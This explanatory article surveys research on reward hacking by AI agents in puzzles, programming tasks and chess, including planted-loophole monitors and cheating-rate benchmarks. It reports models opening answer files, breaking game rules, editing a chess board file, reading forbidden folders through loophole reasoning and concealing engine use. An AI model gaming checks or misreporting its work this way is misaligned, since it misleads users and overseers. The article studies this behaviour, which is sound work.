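| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 36 |
| Average | 12.7 | 34.8 |

The average hack-free win rates were 61.1% on the puzzles with an exposed solution and 55.8% on those with a faulty rule.

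The two average hack rates come from different sets of puzzles, so the gap between them does not show that models prefer faulty rules to exposed answers. Only Wordle, Sudoku and Minesweeper appear in both sets. The sliding puzzle and Tower of Hanoi count only towards the 34.8% average.

Most differences between models in the last column are also too small to interpret. With 25 trajectories, 28% and 40% are three trajectories apart. The models differ more clearly on the exposed solutions, although Grok 4.1 Fast alone raises the average from 8.8% to 12.7%.

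A low rate of exploiting one loophole is weak evidence of a low rate on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened a solution file in one of its trajectories but exploited faulty rules in more than a third. Gemini 3.1 Pro had low rates on both loopholes, but in a set of two-player games it read its opponent's private instructions in 34.3% of trajectories.

### Harder puzzles, warnings and repetition

Roth and colleagues then varied the difficulty of Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the sliding puzzle, with both loopholes available. Wordle went from six guesses to two, Tower of Hanoi from three disks to seven, and the sliding puzzle from 5 random shuffling moves to 50. Each of five models played ten games at each of the five levels of each puzzle, for a total of 750 games. In most combinations of model and puzzle, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty.

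In one Wordle game with two guesses, a model read the game's code and noticed that the software filled in short guesses with letters from the secret word. It planned to exploit this, then found the answer in a file and used that instead.

Harder puzzles make a fair win less likely, but they can also make the loophole more valuable. In Tower of Hanoi, the faulty rule saves two moves with three disks and 114 with seven. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

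The same five models also played these puzzles under different instructions, with ten games for each combination of model, puzzle and type of prompt. Some prompts only told the model to win, some also told it to follow the rules, and some explicitly forbade hacks and unintended behaviour. All five models gamed less as the instructions became stricter, but the strictest prompts did not eliminate gaming. Pressure to win had little effect, and Claude and Gemini used the loopholes less often when threatened with punishment or replacement.

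To study repetition, Roth and colleagues had three models play Wordle with the solution exposed in a file, in 20 trajectories of ten games each. The models often needed several games to find the file. Once a model had opened it, the model almost always opened it again in later games. A model that remembers where the answer was has much less searching to do next time, which is a simpler explanation than Roth and colleagues' description of hacking as "addictive". Pooling the models also exaggerates the pattern, because games that follow a hack come disproportionately from the models that hack most.

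In another Wordle test, with 30 trajectories per setting, the hack rate fell as the researchers hid the answer file more deeply. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always used the answer when the prompt told them where it was, and never did when they had to look for it. A low hack rate can therefore mean that a model doesn't search for the answer, rather than that it would decline to use it.

### The same method on programming tasks

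Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 programming and system-administration tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder called "admin" and recorded any access to those files. Five models attempted every task once under each of five instructions. All of them except Gemini 3.1 Pro were newer than the models in the puzzle tests. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model accessed the files.

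| Model | No warning | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

For four of the models, a vague warning roughly halved the rate, and more specific warnings reduced it much further. The vague warning is the realistic one, because a designer who could name the loophole could remove it. Neither general warning lowered the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read the folder in 16.3% of runs even when told not to.

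Specific bans can create new loopholes. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents. It ran the solution script, then reasoned that running a file might not count as reading it.

### When is a shortcut cheating?

Exploiting a faulty rule check is a clearer case of specification gaming. A model that knows the rules of Tower of Hanoi and puts a large disk on a small one has broken them, even if the software accepts the move. In one game, o3 wrote, "I can cheat by making direct moves, ignoring the rules temporarily". But a weaker model might make an illegal move by mistake. In one sliding-puzzle game, the model's first move swapped two tiles, and the software accepted it. The model then decided to solve the rest of the board with swaps, so at least the later ones were deliberate.

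Opening a file is harder to classify. According to the prompts, the model could access the file system without using up a turn, and they did not forbid opening other files. Roth and colleagues left this ambiguous on purpose, because real instructions seldom list everything an agent may not do. They acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity.

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a chess test from November 2026 that led to a dispute over this ambiguity. The prompt told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the test would measure "your ability to play chess" against the best algorithms, and that only a win would score. The chess engine Stockfish was available on the computer, but the prompt did not list it among the available software. Astra used Stockfish in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and did not mention the engine in its final answer.

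Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a definition under which the model should rely on its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines or forbid tools. Astra did not use the engine in any of its five games and lost them all. When "your ability" was instead replaced with "your own reasoning", without a definition, Astra used the engine in one of ten games.

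The fall from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is far too large to be chance, even with only five games. Hoang also tried 41 prompts three times each, then ran the five most promising another ten times, so the one-in-ten result does not depend on the games used to pick the prompt.

Hoang thinks Astra may have misunderstood the task. Developers train such models to use tools, so "your ability" could reasonably include the tools at hand, and failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long replied that needing such precise wording is dangerous. An experimenter can try many phrasings and see which one works, but someone giving an AI system a real task needs to know beforehand that it will do what they mean.

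Hoang's results make it harder to claim that Astra knowingly cheated, but they do not prove an innocent misunderstanding. Clearer instructions also reduced gaming in the puzzle tests, where some models had written openly about cheating. Long's objection holds either way, because the user gets an engine's moves instead of a measurement of the model's chess. Astra made this worse by not mentioning the engine. In one programming task, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them, though the file monitor would still count that run as a hack.

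Other shortcuts are much harder to defend as interpretations of the task. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 Palisade Research experiment in which models had to beat a chess engine too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs and edited the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

Models often explain their shortcuts in terms that make them sound legitimate. MIRI's survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. A rationale shows that the model noticed the shortcut, but not that it considered it forbidden.

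### The December report of less cheating

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The reports drew on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of AI safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models. The tracker gives each of 20 models a reward-hacking score, which is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

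*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on scenarios in 11 environments, with each model attempting every scenario five times. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, achieving the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. This definition of cheating is wider than one limited to using a planted answer or a faulty rule.

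GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, the Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The samples are small, and the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be noise.

The headline comparison is mostly between companies, but there is some evidence of improvement over time. Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1%, and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 4.1%. The result does not conflict with the chess test, which used an earlier version of Astra and a task with an unusually strong incentive to use the engine.

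It also doesn't conflict with a July report, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The findings are compatible because a model counts as having cheated even if it does so in only one run out of 125.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. This also makes it hard for outsiders to check how it drew the line. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

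### What a planted loophole can miss

The recording is reliable only for the loopholes that the researchers planted, and tasks can contain others. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three models to look for ways to pass the checks on 1,860 programming tasks without doing the work. The models found unplanted shortcuts in 409 tasks, or 22%. Because the models were told to cheat, this figure shows how many tasks are exploitable, not how often models exploit them unprompted.

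In the programming study, Roth and colleagues therefore call their rates a lower bound on the true amount of reward hacking. A lower bound accounts for missed exploits, but the monitor can also overcount. It detects access to a file but not the reason for it, so an agent that searched every file for a keyword would trigger it. The folder's note describes the solutions and tests but doesn't tell the agent to stay out, so it doesn't establish that access is reward hacking.

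Hack rates also depend heavily on the test. When given no warning, four of the five models in that study accessed the planted files in 23% to 45% of runs. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions so a model can pass only by cheating, the same four cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, they cheated on at most 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often with the planted files but least often on ImpossibleBench. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which uses more natural shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models.

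A model may also suspect that it is being tested. If it finds a file containing the answer to a word game, it may see the file as bait and leave it alone, even though it would take a similar shortcut in real work. Or it may conclude that finding the file is part of the game. Transformer, a news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, and OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its own alignment tests can show.

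Tasks that resemble real work are harder to recognise as tests. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its Sol model did. But real work has no planted loophole to monitor, so a person or another model has to judge what the agent did.
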